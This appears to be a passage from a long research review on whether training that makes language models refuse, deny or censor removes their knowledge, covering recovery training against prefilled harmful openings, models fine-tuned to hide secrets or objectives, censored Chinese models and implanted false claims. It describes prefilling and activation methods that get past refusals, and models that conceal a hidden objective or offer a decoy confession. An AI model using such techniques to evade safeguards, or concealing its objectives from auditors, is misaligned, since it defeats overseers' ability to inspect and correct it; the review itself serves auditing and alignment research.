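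This prediction needs qualifying because a story, like a refusal, becomes easier to predict as it goes on. After several sentences about a town without trams, the model may assign horse buses a high probability simply because they fit, and this autoregressive consistency would reduce the gradient. Only details that the model can't infer from the preceding text will remain surprising. True details can be surprising too, since an unfamiliar street name produces a large gradient whether or not the street exists. A model might also learn all the details of the story and still use its old information about trams in other contexts.

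### Training on replies that begin badly

If training is shallow because models never see recoveries from a bad opening, developers can supply them. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful reply h and a refusal r. They showed the model the request followed by the first k tokens of the harmful reply, and trained it to produce the refusal from there. To preserve its other behaviour, they also trained it on ordinary requests, x′, with the answers, y′, that it had originally given. The loss was the average of

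α × [−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − α) × [−log P(y′ | x′)]

with α set to 0.2. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise they chose k at random between 1 and 100. The resulting text is incoherent, since a reply that has begun to comply suddenly refuses, and for that reason it hardly ever occurs in ordinary training data. It also makes the refusal very surprising at a late position, which is where Lyu and colleagues' analysis says the gradient is normally missing.

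Qi and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been through safety training, and compared its replies after harmful openings of different lengths:

| Length of the prefilled opening | Harmful replies before recovery training | Harmful replies after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

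Recovery training also moved the model's predictions much further from the base model's at the later tokens of harmful replies. It reduced general usefulness only slightly. In a comparison with an older OpenAI model, the judge preferred the model's answers 49.5 per cent of the time, down from 51.8 per cent. However, the recovery-trained model remained vulnerable to further fine-tuning on harmful examples. Lyu and colleagues also found that this kind of training transferred poorly to cases where harmful text appeared partway through a refusal.

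*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It collects unsafe beginnings from the model's own reasoning, has the model continue from them, and rewards continuations that return to safe reasoning and a safe answer. The model therefore practices continuations that, according to Qi and colleagues' explanation, it would otherwise almost never try.

### Suppression further into the reply

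Training can also affect later tokens without recovery examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) kept the DPO loss but changed the order of the training pairs. They counted a pair as easy if the untrained model's reply was closer in meaning to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. Training moved from easy to hard pairs in three stages. At the start of each new stage, the model from the previous stage replaced P₀ in the DPO formula.

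To see how far the effects reached, they measured per-token suppression, which is the fall in the log-probability of each token in an unsafe reply:

δ(t) = log P_before(token t) − log P_after(token t)

"Before" means before safety training, and each probability depends on the request and the earlier tokens of the unsafe reply. Unlike KL divergence, δ measures the change only for the token in the unsafe reply. Kumar and colleagues averaged δ over 200 replies and three models. Between positions 20 and 100, mean suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, a typical token became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum.

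The figure of 3.3 shows that standard DPO can affect tokens well beyond the opening. DPO trains on the whole rejected reply, so it acts on continuations that a model in reinforcement learning might never write. The curriculum's effect was mainly stronger throughout the reply, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as deeper. Total suppression over the reply roughly tripled, while suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose by a factor of 2.7.

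Changing P₀ between stages may account for part of the gain. It resets the measured gap between the two replies to zero, which restores the weight on each pair after earlier training has reduced it. Consistent with this, the model's preference for safe replies jumped at the start of each new stage. After a prefilled harmful opening, the curriculum models also gave fewer harmful replies than the standard DPO models: 29.1 per cent compared with 41.6 for Llama-3-8B, 23.5 with 60.0 for Qwen3-8B, and 15.3 with 34.2 for Yi-1.5-9B.

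### Recovery skill or changed belief

A model that returns to its trained answer after a contrary opening has passed the prefill test, but it may have learned only to change course. Young's proposed penalty could have this effect. It applies whenever a model fails to produce a recovery token, such as "Sorry", after a bad opening. Beyond the harm horizon, the ideal solution adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. If the base model would recover 1 per cent of the time, adding 5 to the log-odds raises this to 60 per cent. All the other tokens become less likely by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change.

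Suppose a developer gives the tram model recovery training, and a researcher then prefills its reply with "Yes, the tramway opened in". The base model gave 1901 a probability of 60 per cent and 1902 20 per cent. The trained model assigns 97 per cent probability to withdrawing the statement and returning to the denial, which leaves 1.8 per cent for 1901 and 0.6 per cent for 1902. 1901 is still three times as likely as 1902. Suppression of "1901" is about 3.5, slightly more than the average that Kumar and colleagues measured for standard DPO, even though the model's information about the tramway is intact.

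Switching to a refusal probably doesn't explain all of the suppression in their models. If the standard DPO models had switched with about 96 per cent probability at every position, they probably wouldn't have given harmful replies to between 34 and 60 per cent of the prefilled requests. The models may also have learned to prefer other wordings, or a few tokens that became far less likely may have raised the average. The suppression measure can't distinguish these possibilities because it records only how much less likely a token became, not what replaced it.

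Similar training on reasoning problems suggests that recovery is a fairly general skill. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) gives a model the beginning of a faulty solution and computes the loss only on the corrected continuation, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat the mistake. A model could improve at this just by making better use of the mathematics it had already learned. The training examples determine which way the model recovers. In the tram case, it would use the same skill to abandon a true statement and return to a false one.

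A real change of belief would also produce recovery. A person who had become convinced that the town never had trams would take back a "Yes" too. To separate the two explanations, researchers need questions that the recovery training didn't cover and that give the model nothing to retract. For example, they could ask the model to plan a journey across the town in 1910 and see whether the route includes a tram.

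## Experiments on models trained to deny what they know

If a model denies that a town had trams but includes one when planning a 1910 journey there, it evidently still uses the fact that the town had them. A prefilled reply alone can't provide this kind of evidence. Cywiński and colleagues obtained it in an October 2025 study by fine-tuning each model to use a particular fact but deny knowing it, and checking that the fact guided the model's other answers. They then compared ways of getting the model to reveal the fact.

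### Teaching a fact and its denial

The first kind of model plays a guessing game. The researchers trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, which was "gold", "moon" or "flag". The word never appears in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints. The hints for "gold" mention wedding rings, Olympic victories and a substance that doesn't tarnish.

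The second model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary request along with an extra instruction in Base64, a standard way to encode text as letters and digits. It learned to follow the extra instruction, for example by replying in the style of a telegram, without revealing it.

The third kind answers as though it knows the user's gender. When a user asks how much iron they need each day, the version trained on female users recommends 18 mg and the version trained on male users recommends 8 mg. Both are based on Gemma 2 9B.

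A separate set of examples taught each model to conceal its secret:

| Secret | Examples that teach the fact | Examples that teach concealment | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 300 | 150 | about 10 minutes |
| Encoded instruction | 43,092 | 5,000 | about 8 hours |
| User's gender | 500 | 225 | about 30 minutes |

In the gender set, 150 of the 225 examples are refusals to state the user's gender. The researchers added the other 75 because the model kept confusing questions about "my gender" with questions about "your gender".

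This design limits what the results can show about other models. The refusals are short and formulaic, much like the safety refusals that Qi and colleagues studied, so training on them may have changed mostly the opening words of the models' responses, which would make the refusals unusually easy to get past. The models also learned the fact and the denial in a single fine-tuning run, so they never had a period of stating the fact openly. A disclosure after a prefilled opening therefore contradicts the trained denial but isn't strictly a reversion, and it doesn't show whether old information can survive later training against it. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that secrets that arise during longer and more complex training may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to extract.

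### Checking that the models use the fact

To find out whether the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required the secret but didn't ask for it. They asked the secret-word models to think of any word and give a hint about it, collected 1,000 hints, and had GPT-4 rate how clearly each one pointed to the secret word. They tested the encoded-instruction model on 20 instructions it had not seen in training. The gender models answered 400 two-option questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender.

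The base models scored at or near chance. The fine-tuned models did much better, scoring about as well as base models that had the secret in their prompt.

Some of the gender questions are close to the training examples. Iron intake appears in both, so a model could answer that question by remembering a number. Memory is a weaker explanation for answers about the user's sex chromosomes, unless the training examples also covered them. The encoded instruction differs because the secret is in the prompt and the base model can already decode some Base64, so part of what that model has learned to hide is a skill it already had.

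Even with these reservations, the check justifies describing these models as suppressing what they know. A model that completes a prefilled sentence about the user's gender with "female" might only be producing a plausible ending. Here, though, the same information also affects the health advice the model gives without a prefill. This does not settle whether the model believes the information it uses.

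### A second model has to guess the secret

Cywiński and colleagues scored each method by whether it helped a smaller model, the auditor, guess the secret. The auditor was told what kind of secret to look for. It received one exchange with the test model, plus the method's output, and had one guess at the word or the gender. It had five guesses at the encoded instruction. GPT-4.1 compared each of the five with the true instruction, and the best one counted. The auditor for this task was Llama 3.1 8B, which can't decode Base64 and so couldn't read the secret from the prompt.

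The main comparison used direct questions about the secret, which the test models usually refuse to answer. A refusal gives the auditor no useful information, but an auditor that guesses the user's gender at random will still be right half the time, so the baseline for the gender scores is 50 per cent.

### Prefilled replies and user turns

Prefilling the model's reply and sampling from the user's turn each succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The second method comes from Marks and colleagues, who suggested that secrecy might be tied to the assistant persona.

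For the gender models, this means writing as a user who states their own gender. The researchers averaged the scores over the male and female versions, so always giving whichever gender is more common in such text would have scored only 50 per cent and can't explain the result.

The wording of the opener strongly affected results for the models hiding the user's gender. Before the main test, the researchers tried ten openers for each kind of model on a separate set of questions. For the encoded instruction, all ten scored 98 or 100 per cent. For the gender models, all ten announced that the user's gender was about to follow, but their scores ranged from 44.6 to 88.0 per cent. Five scored between 44.6 and 53.3 per cent, about the same as guessing.

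A researcher who had tried only one of those five would have found no sign of a fact that the model was using. The researchers could pick the best opener because they knew the secret. Nobody could choose in this way for a real model with an unknown secret, so a success rate above 90 per cent probably overstates what a single prefilled reply will reveal. Sampling from the user's turn was also sensitive to wording. For the secret word and the gender, the researchers chose from 100 combinations of an assistant message and a user opening.

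### Adding noise and reading internal states

Prefilling only requires control over the text. Other methods act on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. One of them, called fuzzing, adds random noise, ε, to the activations, h, at one layer:

h′ = h + ε

Each component of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The noise is meant to disrupt what the model has learned about concealment while leaving the secret intact. Fuzzing alone barely helped, and the small gains came mostly from less coherent text, which sometimes included a clue such as an emoji associated with one gender. Adding noise to a prefilled reply made disclosure less likely for the gender and encoded-instruction models. Cywiński and colleagues describe the same combination as highly effective for the secret word, but the best of the ten openers in their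 preliminary test reached only 2.0 per cent.

The researchers also read the activations directly. The logit lens applies the last step of the model's computation to activations from a middle layer, which gives a list of the tokens that the model seems to favour at that point. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. To find the informative ones, the researchers scored each feature, f, by

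score(f) = average activation of f × log(1/d)

where d is how often the feature is active in ordinary text. The second factor lowers the scores of features that are active almost everywhere.

Both methods helped the auditor. On ordinary requests, the same readings from the base model generally did not help, so the signal came from the fine-tuning. The encoded instruction was a partial exception because the base model could already decode it. When the researchers asked about the secret directly, reading the activations usually worked less well than prefilling. Their explanation is that a model can refuse without using the secret, in which case the secret may not appear in the activations. With a prefilled reply, the model has to use the secret to produce the next token.

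### Why the secret word stayed hidden

Prefilling did poorly on the secret-word models. In the preliminary test, all ten prefilled openings scored 0 per cent, although the models gave good hints about their words. To find out why, Cywiński and colleagues took 1,000 samples after a prefilled opening from the model whose secret word was "gold". The model rarely refused, so the opening got past the trained refusal. But it rarely said "gold", and often named a wrong word, such as "secret".

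The researchers noticed that the right word occasionally appeared in another language, so they tried asking for it in 20 languages. The question alone didn't work, but combining it with the prefilled opening greatly raised the success rate. They suggest that fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English token "gold" but not its translations, so the model couldn't produce the word in English even when the prefill led it to start revealing the secret.

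This explanation fits several other results. Sampling from the user's turn also did poorly on these models, as expected if the obstacle is a token, since the token is the same whoever is speaking. In one example, the logit lens showed translations of "gold" in several languages while the model was giving a hint. The training data are a likely cause. In a conversation full of hints about gold, the base model might write "gold" in many places, but the training example always continues with something else. Training on these examples should lower the word's probability throughout the reply, not only at the opening. Comparing the probability of "gold" in the base and trained models after the same neutral text would test this more directly.

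An earlier study suggests that context matters too. In May 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 models of this kind, each with a different word. They prefilled the reply either with no user message before it, or after three rounds of hints and a direct request for the word:

| Method | Correct guesses | Models that revealed the word at least once in ten attempts |
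|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0% | 0% |
| Prefilled reply with no conversation | 2.0% | 15% |
| Prefilled reply after three hints and a request | 57.5% | 70% |
| Another model guessing from a hint | 54.5% | 95% |

Cywiński and colleagues describe the hints as warming the model up, so that it is actively processing its secret word. But the model can also read the hints, which remain in the text. Another model could guess the word from a single hint 54.5 per cent of the time, so the test models may have inferred the word from their own hints. The higher score therefore isn't clear evidence that prefilling the reply drew out information stored in the weights.

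Once they had some context, these models said the English word in more than half of the attempts. If the later models were similar, token suppression probably does not fully explain their failure. However, the two groups were trained somewhat differently, and the later models were also trained on 150 examples of refusing to reveal the word.

Whatever the full explanation, the secret-word models used their words reliably and still failed the prefill test. So a trained assertion that survives a forced opening is weak evidence that the model has lost the information it denies having. In the tram case, a model might fail to write "tram" after a suitable opening but still describe rails in the high street or give the answer in French.

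### Hidden objectives and trained self-reports

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to keep this objective secret. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) reported in *Spilling the Beans* that prefilling recovered only partial hints about the objective. Such an objective may be harder to extract than a word or a gender because no single token expresses it.

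Li and colleagues tried training models to report their objectives instead. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, which never mention hidden objectives.

They then gave the model four long tasks, each with a hidden objective and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, the model helped a user book travel while secretly favouring an expensive airline. Afterwards, the researchers questioned the model. They divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least half of ten repeated interviews. For comparison, they used a fabricated earlier turn in which the assistant admits to having a secret objective. They couldn't prefill GPT-4.1's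 replies because OpenAI doesn't offer this, so they tested prefilling on Claude Sonnet 4, without any fine-tuning:

| Model | Method | Details recovered across the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Questions only | 0% |
| | Fabricated admission | 0% |
| | Self-report training | 28–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Questions only | up to 40% |
| | Fabricated admission | up to 71% |
| | Prefilled reply | 100% |

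These figures show that a prefilled reply can succeed where a fabricated turn falls short. After the fabricated admission, GPT-4.1 could still open its next reply with a denial. The figures don't show whether prefilling works better than self-report training, because no experiment tested both methods on the same model and Claude disclosed more from the start.

Self-report training may also have worked partly by making GPT-4.1 less obedient. On a separate test, the model followed a developer's instruction over a conflicting one from the user 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent before the training. The effect also depended on the model learning to give the false answers itself. When the researchers supplied those answers and trained the model only on the admissions, later questioning recovered no details on any task.

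The larger limitation is that the objectives were in the prompt. The models were told to keep quiet rather than trained to, so the results are only indirect evidence about trained assertions. Li and colleagues warn that objectives acquired in training may work differently, and that a model may pursue one without being able to describe it. Research on test models in general has a similar problem, so Casademunt and colleagues studied models that developers had censored for their own reasons.

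In a further experiment, the researchers gave the models an innocent decoy objective to mention if anyone became suspicious. Prefilling then recovered 40 to 48 per cent less from Claude on three of the four tasks. Claude named the decoy in nearly every interview. It often completed the prefilled sentence with the decoy, added invented details, and corrected itself only in its last answer. The self-report model mentioned the decoy in 10 to 32 per cent of interviews, and on three tasks it revealed as much as before.

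An investigator who didn't know the true objective might repeat the interview and trust the most common answer. With the decoy in place, doing so would have led them to accept a false confession.

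## Deployed models trained to give official answers

In March 2026, Casademunt and colleagues published a study of censored models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax. They measured how much prefilled replies and other methods increase the number of correct answers to politically sensitive questions.

### The questions and the scoring

GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Tibet, Falun Gong and COVID. The researchers put each question to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B five times and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers, using 90 for the main test and ten for choosing settings. The results therefore describe the model on some of its worst questions. Grading at this stage placed refusals halfway between true and false answers, so the selection favoured questions the model answers falsely over those it declines.

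To get reference facts, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship. GPT-5.2 extracted the factual claims, and Gemini 3 Flash checked them after near-duplicates were removed. For a question about the detention of the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008, one fact is that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms. Because language models did all of this work, the facts could include mistakes that American models share.

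Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies. It marked a reply as a refusal only if it contained no information, and scored each reply's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness. It then checked whether the reply mentioned each reference fact, contradicted it or left it out. The researchers scored replies individually and also pooled ten replies to each question to see which facts came out over a longer interrogation.

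### Restating the question

The table compares ordinary chat, with reasoning switched off, with three kinds of forced continuation:

| Model | Method | Honesty score | Facts mentioned per reply | Replies with falsehoods | Refusals | Facts mentioned across ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary chat | 42.8 | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% | 68.8% |
| | Prefilled reply | 53.4 | 52.3% | 29.0% | 2.2% | 77.4% |
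| | User's turn | 37.9 | 46.6% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 53.6% |
| | Plain text | 62.9 | 53.5% | 16.9% | 5.2% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Ordinary chat | 17.2 | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% | 26.5% |
| | Prefilled reply | 23.1 | 21.5% | 48.3% | 9.0% | 36.7% |
| | User's turn | 15.5 | 8.6% | 14.9% | 0.2% | 18.4% |
| | Plain text | 34.8 | 29.2% | 29.4% | 5.1% | 60.9% |

For comparison, GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.0 for honesty and mentioned 97.8 per cent of the facts across ten replies, though the facts originally came from its own answers.

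The prefilled replies in the table only restated the question as the start of a sentence. Casademunt and colleagues also tried fixed openers, including one that suggested official accounts were hiding something, but chose the restated question for both models after tests on the ten development questions. This choice is the most important control in the study, because if an opener hints that the official account is false, a critic can object that the researchers supplied the answer. A restated question adds nothing to what the user has already asked, so any names, dates and events that follow come from the model.

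The opener also did not determine what the model would claim. A model could evidently still give the official answer by wording it to fit the opener's grammar. In one sample, when asked which restrictions on Tibetan Buddhist practice human rights groups had reported, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking completed the restated question by calling the reports inaccurate, and went on to contradict 22 reference facts. When Qwen3-32B had to continue a sentence about how Liu Xiaobo's relatives were treated after his Nobel Prize, it sometimes wrote that the authorities had acted in accordance with the law.

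For the smaller model, prefilling halved refusals but did not reduce falsehoods, which rose from 45.4 to 48.3 per cent, a change within the margin of error. Its higher honesty score therefore probably came mostly from answers replacing refusals. For Qwen3-32B, prefilling reduced both refusals and falsehoods. The lack of reasoning before a prefilled answer doesn't explain this improvement, because in ordinary chat Qwen3-32B scored about the same with reasoning switched on (42.1) as with it off (42.8).

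Qwen3-32B mentioned 68.8 per cent of the facts across ten ordinary replies, and prefilling added fewer than nine percentage points. Most of the evidence that this model retains the information therefore comes from unforced replies. The other methods matter more for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which mentioned only 26.5 per cent of the facts in ordinary chat.

### The user's turn and plain text

Having the model write the user's next message worked very well on the test models that concealed an encoded instruction or the user's gender. On these two models it lowered the honesty score, although the drop for the smaller one, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, was within the margin of error. That model usually stopped after a few words, which is also why its falsehoods fell so sharply, and 60.9 per cent of the facts appeared in none of the ten samples. Qwen3-32B tended to finish the user's message and then write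 a new assistant reply, which was almost always censored.

The kind of information probably matters too. Users can state their gender in one word, and do so in ordinary conversation. But users who ask about the Tiananmen protests seldom explain them at length, so a model that imitates a user is unlikely to state the facts, whether or not it learned them.

Plain text gave the best results of the three, but describing the speaker in the transcript as "unbiased" also indicates what sort of answer should follow. The two alternative texts described the speaker too, one as an assistant whose lines a human author was writing and the other as a truthful Claude model, so none of the three separates the effect of changing the speaker from the effect of changing the format.

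Another result suggests that a change of speaker isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers instructed Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in an ordinary chat to act as a neutral encyclopedia, its honesty score rose only from 17.2 to 19.8, while refusals roughly doubled to 35.4 per cent. With plain text, the score reached 34.8. The comparison is imperfect, since an instruction steers the model towards a new character less strongly than a transcript in which that character is about to speak.

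### Loosening the censorship without forcing an answer

The highest honesty score for Qwen3-32B, 66.1, came from a method that let the model begin its own reply. Casademunt and colleagues placed 16 earlier questions and answers in the conversation before the sensitive question. They took the questions from TruthfulQA and used truthful answers the model had written. Earlier conversation on random subjects also raised the score considerably, so much of the effect seems to come from having a longer conversation rather than from continuing a pattern of honesty. The researchers suggest that the censorship training may have less effect after several turns. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and was smaller at 32.

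This result makes every forced continuation in the study harder to interpret. If unrelated text loosens the censorship, part of the gain from a long plain-text transcript may also come from the extra text. The result also shows that the trained behaviour depends on more than the reply's opening tokens, which the model generated itself in this experiment.

Further training had a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned both models on conversations in which a user asks whether the assistant's last reply was honest and the assistant answers truthfully. Qwen3-32B generated these conversations, none of which concerned the censored subjects. Across ten replies, the share of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mentioned rose from 26.5 to 73.2 per cent. Training on general honesty can't teach a model when Liu Xiaobo was arrested or what Charter 08 demanded, so for the smaller model, this result is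 stronger evidence of retained information than the prefilled replies.

Even training on ordinary instruction data raised honesty scores, but training on the same questions with answers from a DeepSeek model did not. The original answers may have both weakened the model's censorship and shifted its general outlook. Casademunt and colleagues found that no method eliminated false replies.

### Larger models

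The researchers then tried plain text and the 16 earlier questions on three much larger models. The figures are the shares of reference facts mentioned across ten replies:

| Model | Ordinary chat | Plain text | After 16 earlier questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

With plain text, the share of facts that the models contradicted fell from 25–32 per cent to 2–7 per cent. In ordinary chat, DeepSeek-R1-0528 mentioned about as few facts as the small Qwen model did, but it revealed far more with either method. This is probably because a larger model has learned more of the facts, so censorship accounts for more of what its ordinary answers omit. The experiment did not include prefilled replies, so it doesn't show how well a restated question would work on models of this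 size.

DeepSeek-R1-0528 often mentioned the earlier questions in its reasoning before deciding how to answer. In one example, it inferred from them that the user was curious and had no strong ideological bias. The extra conversation may therefore have changed what the model inferred about the user, as well as weakening a trained habit.

In plain text, DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 frequently went on to invent more examples of censored questions, each with an official answer and a more accurate one. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that these models know which subjects China censors. This doesn't show that the models know anything about their own training, because Chinese censorship is widely documented and they could have learned about it from ordinary text.

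GLM, MiMo and Kimi models, which also come from Chinese developers, had high honesty scores in ordinary chat, though Kimi showed some signs of censorship.

### Judging their own false answers

A model that can recognize its official answers as false has more than a few stray facts left over from pretraining. To test for this, Casademunt and colleagues showed the two smaller Qwen models their own replies, presented them as another model's work, and asked whether they were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on truthful and untruthful replies, so guessing gives 50 per cent:

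| Who judged the replies, and how | Replies from Qwen3-32B | Replies from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, as another model's work | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked to confess | 75.3% | 34.4% |

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking identified 95.5 per cent of its untruthful replies, almost as many as GPT-4.1 mini. It lost accuracy by also rejecting 29.0 per cent of its truthful replies, but that figure is uncertain because it had produced few of them.

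In the confession test, the researchers asked the model, in the same conversation, whether its last reply had contained inaccurate or biased statements. The smaller model said yes for only 20.5 per cent of its untruthful replies, but for 51.6 per cent of its truthful ones. Training may have taught it to defend the official account when speaking as the assistant, or it may have stayed consistent with what it had just written.

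The good results on "another model's work" may not show that a model can identify which claims in a reply are wrong. The question covered bias and evasion as well as accuracy, and government statements have a recognizable style, so a model could reject a reply just for sounding like a press release.

The same doubt applies to the simple classifiers that the researchers trained on the models' activations, using identical statements paired with instructions to be truthful or untruthful. The classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 71.3 per cent on the larger model's replies and 82.7 per cent on the smaller model's. The researchers count this as evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. On TruthfulQA, however, the classifiers scored only 0.61 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so they barely detected truth in general.

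### Prefilled reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before replying, so a researcher can add to that reasoning before the model answers or refuses. Rager and Bau (2025) did this in *Auditing AI Bias* within days of the model's release. When a user asked about the Tiananmen protests, the model normally replied that it wasn't sure how to approach the question and offered to discuss mathematics instead. When the researchers supplied a few words of reasoning that claimed knowledge of the subject but gave no details, the model described the protesters' demands, martial law, the use of military force and the censorship that followed.

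Another opener was a claim that fine-tuning had made certain subjects off limits, and the model continued it with a list. In English it named particular events and movements, while in Chinese it listed broad categories such as misconduct by the government or the Communist Party. This opener presupposes that a list exists, and a model could produce one from what it has read about Chinese censorship. Rager and Bau cautioned that they did not yet understand the causal connection between such lists and the model's behaviour.

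In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used prefilled text to make models name sensitive subjects, then checked each subject by sending ordinary requests about it without any prefill. A subject counted as forbidden only if the model refused at least half of those requests. On Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published its safety training data, this method found 83 per cent of the topics that the model had learned to refuse, compared with 77 per cent for asking the model directly. On DeepSeek-R1-70B, asking directly revealed none of the politically sensitive subjects, whereas prefilled reasoning revealed many, including Taiwan, protests and human rights.

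DeepSeek-R1-70B is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which did not refuse these subjects. This is the closest case here to a comparison before and after training, and it is good evidence that DeepSeek's fine-tuning introduced the refusals. The method can't distinguish deliberate training from an accidental side effect, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek intended them.

In a set of 300 replies from this model, 96 per cent of refusals came with an empty reasoning passage, a pattern the researchers call "thought suppression". But only 60 per cent of the replies with an empty passage were refusals. The others included brief answers to harmless questions and longer answers that followed the official line. Forcing the passage to be empty on 100 harmless questions produced only three refusals, so an empty passage alone is rarely enough to cause one.

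*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a different pattern in DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning on 99 heavily censored topics contained sensitive keywords that were missing from its final replies. The model wrote this reasoning without a prefill, so an opener can't have suggested the content. The keywords are less informative than a full account of an event would be, though, because the reasoning may only repeat words from the question.

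Old behaviour can also persist after training meant to remove it. Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-70B to answer political questions it had refused. Rager and colleagues found that the new model discussed these subjects freely at full precision. When they stored its weights in 8 bits each, a common way to save memory, it again refused to discuss ten groups of them. The fine-tuning had evidently suppressed the earlier refusals so weakly that small rounding errors could restore them. Perplexity's service ran the 8-bit version until the company fixed the problem in April 2025.

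### Where a false answer comes from

Together, these results are strong evidence that the models retain much of the censored information, but they reveal less about why a model gives any particular false answer. Casademunt and colleagues did not compare the Qwen models with their base versions, and the developers have not published the relevant training data. A correct answer after a prefilled opening therefore can't strictly be called a reversion, because nobody has shown how the model answered before fine-tuning. Some official answers could come from pretraining, since a model trained on Chinese state media will learn the official account alongside others.

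Other false answers look like ignorance. When Qwen3-32B generated the user's turn in a conversation about Liu Xiaobo's family, it described threats and harassment but called his wife Xiao Bingwen. Her name is Liu Xia, which the model gave in some of its plain-text completions. A made-up name serves no obvious political purpose, so the error probably comes from unreliable recall, which removing the censorship would not fix.

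Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tried to remove the censorship from inside four models. He averaged each model's activations on politically sensitive questions and on matched ordinary ones, and took the difference as a direction, v, scaled to length one. He then subtracted that direction from the activations, h, as the model answered:

h′ = h − α × (h · v) × v

Here h · v measures how strongly the activations point in the sensitive direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. After the removal, three of the models gave accurate answers. The fourth made up wrong events or details in 72 per cent of its replies. Frank attributes this to factual knowledge and censorship being entangled in that model, so that removing the censorship also damages the knowledge.

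His study also gives a reason to be cautious about automatic grading, because AI judges detected political evasion two to three times as often as a human rater did. This problem should affect Casademunt and colleagues' comparisons between methods less than their absolute scores, if the judge makes similar errors throughout.

Censored models may also be giving fewer of the short refusals that prefilling bypasses most easily. Frank found that refusals in one model family fell from 25 per cent to zero over three generations, while its scores for promoting the official narrative rose to the top of his scale. If developers train models on detailed official accounts, the effects should extend further into a reply, judging by Lyu and colleagues' argument about surprising tokens.

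*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that four Chinese models deflected 23 per cent of political questions asked in Chinese, for example by directing users to official channels, but only 2 per cent of those asked in English. Casademunt and colleagues asked their questions in English, so their results may not apply to conversations in Chinese.

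## Models taught false claims

No one has shown what the censored Chinese models said before fine-tuning. By contrast, researchers who teach a model a falsehood can compare the model with its earlier version, and they know what the training text contained. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 claims in models and tested whether the models would keep asserting them under pressure.

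### Implanting the claims

The researchers sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number of claims | Example | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history that contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
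| Events before the end of the training data | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Reports that contradict it |
| Events after the end of the training data | 5 | The US never implemented the tariffs it announced in April 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |

A model can't revert on claims of the last grade, because it has no earlier answer to return to.

Each claim came with several paragraphs of supporting detail. In the false Kansas story, for example, the amendment passed by 52 to 48 per cent and immediately triggered a six-week abortion ban. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods. The first was prompting, for which Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions and the researchers used the most effective. The second was direct editing, in which an algorithm called AlphaEdit changed some of the model's weights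 so that the model linked a subject such as cake baking to a new answer. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that all treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

Another model judged whether each reply agreed with the false account or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous replies. Discarding them makes the scores easier to interpret but loses replies in which the tested model wavered, which would help show how firmly it held a claim.

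### Doubt, critique and debate

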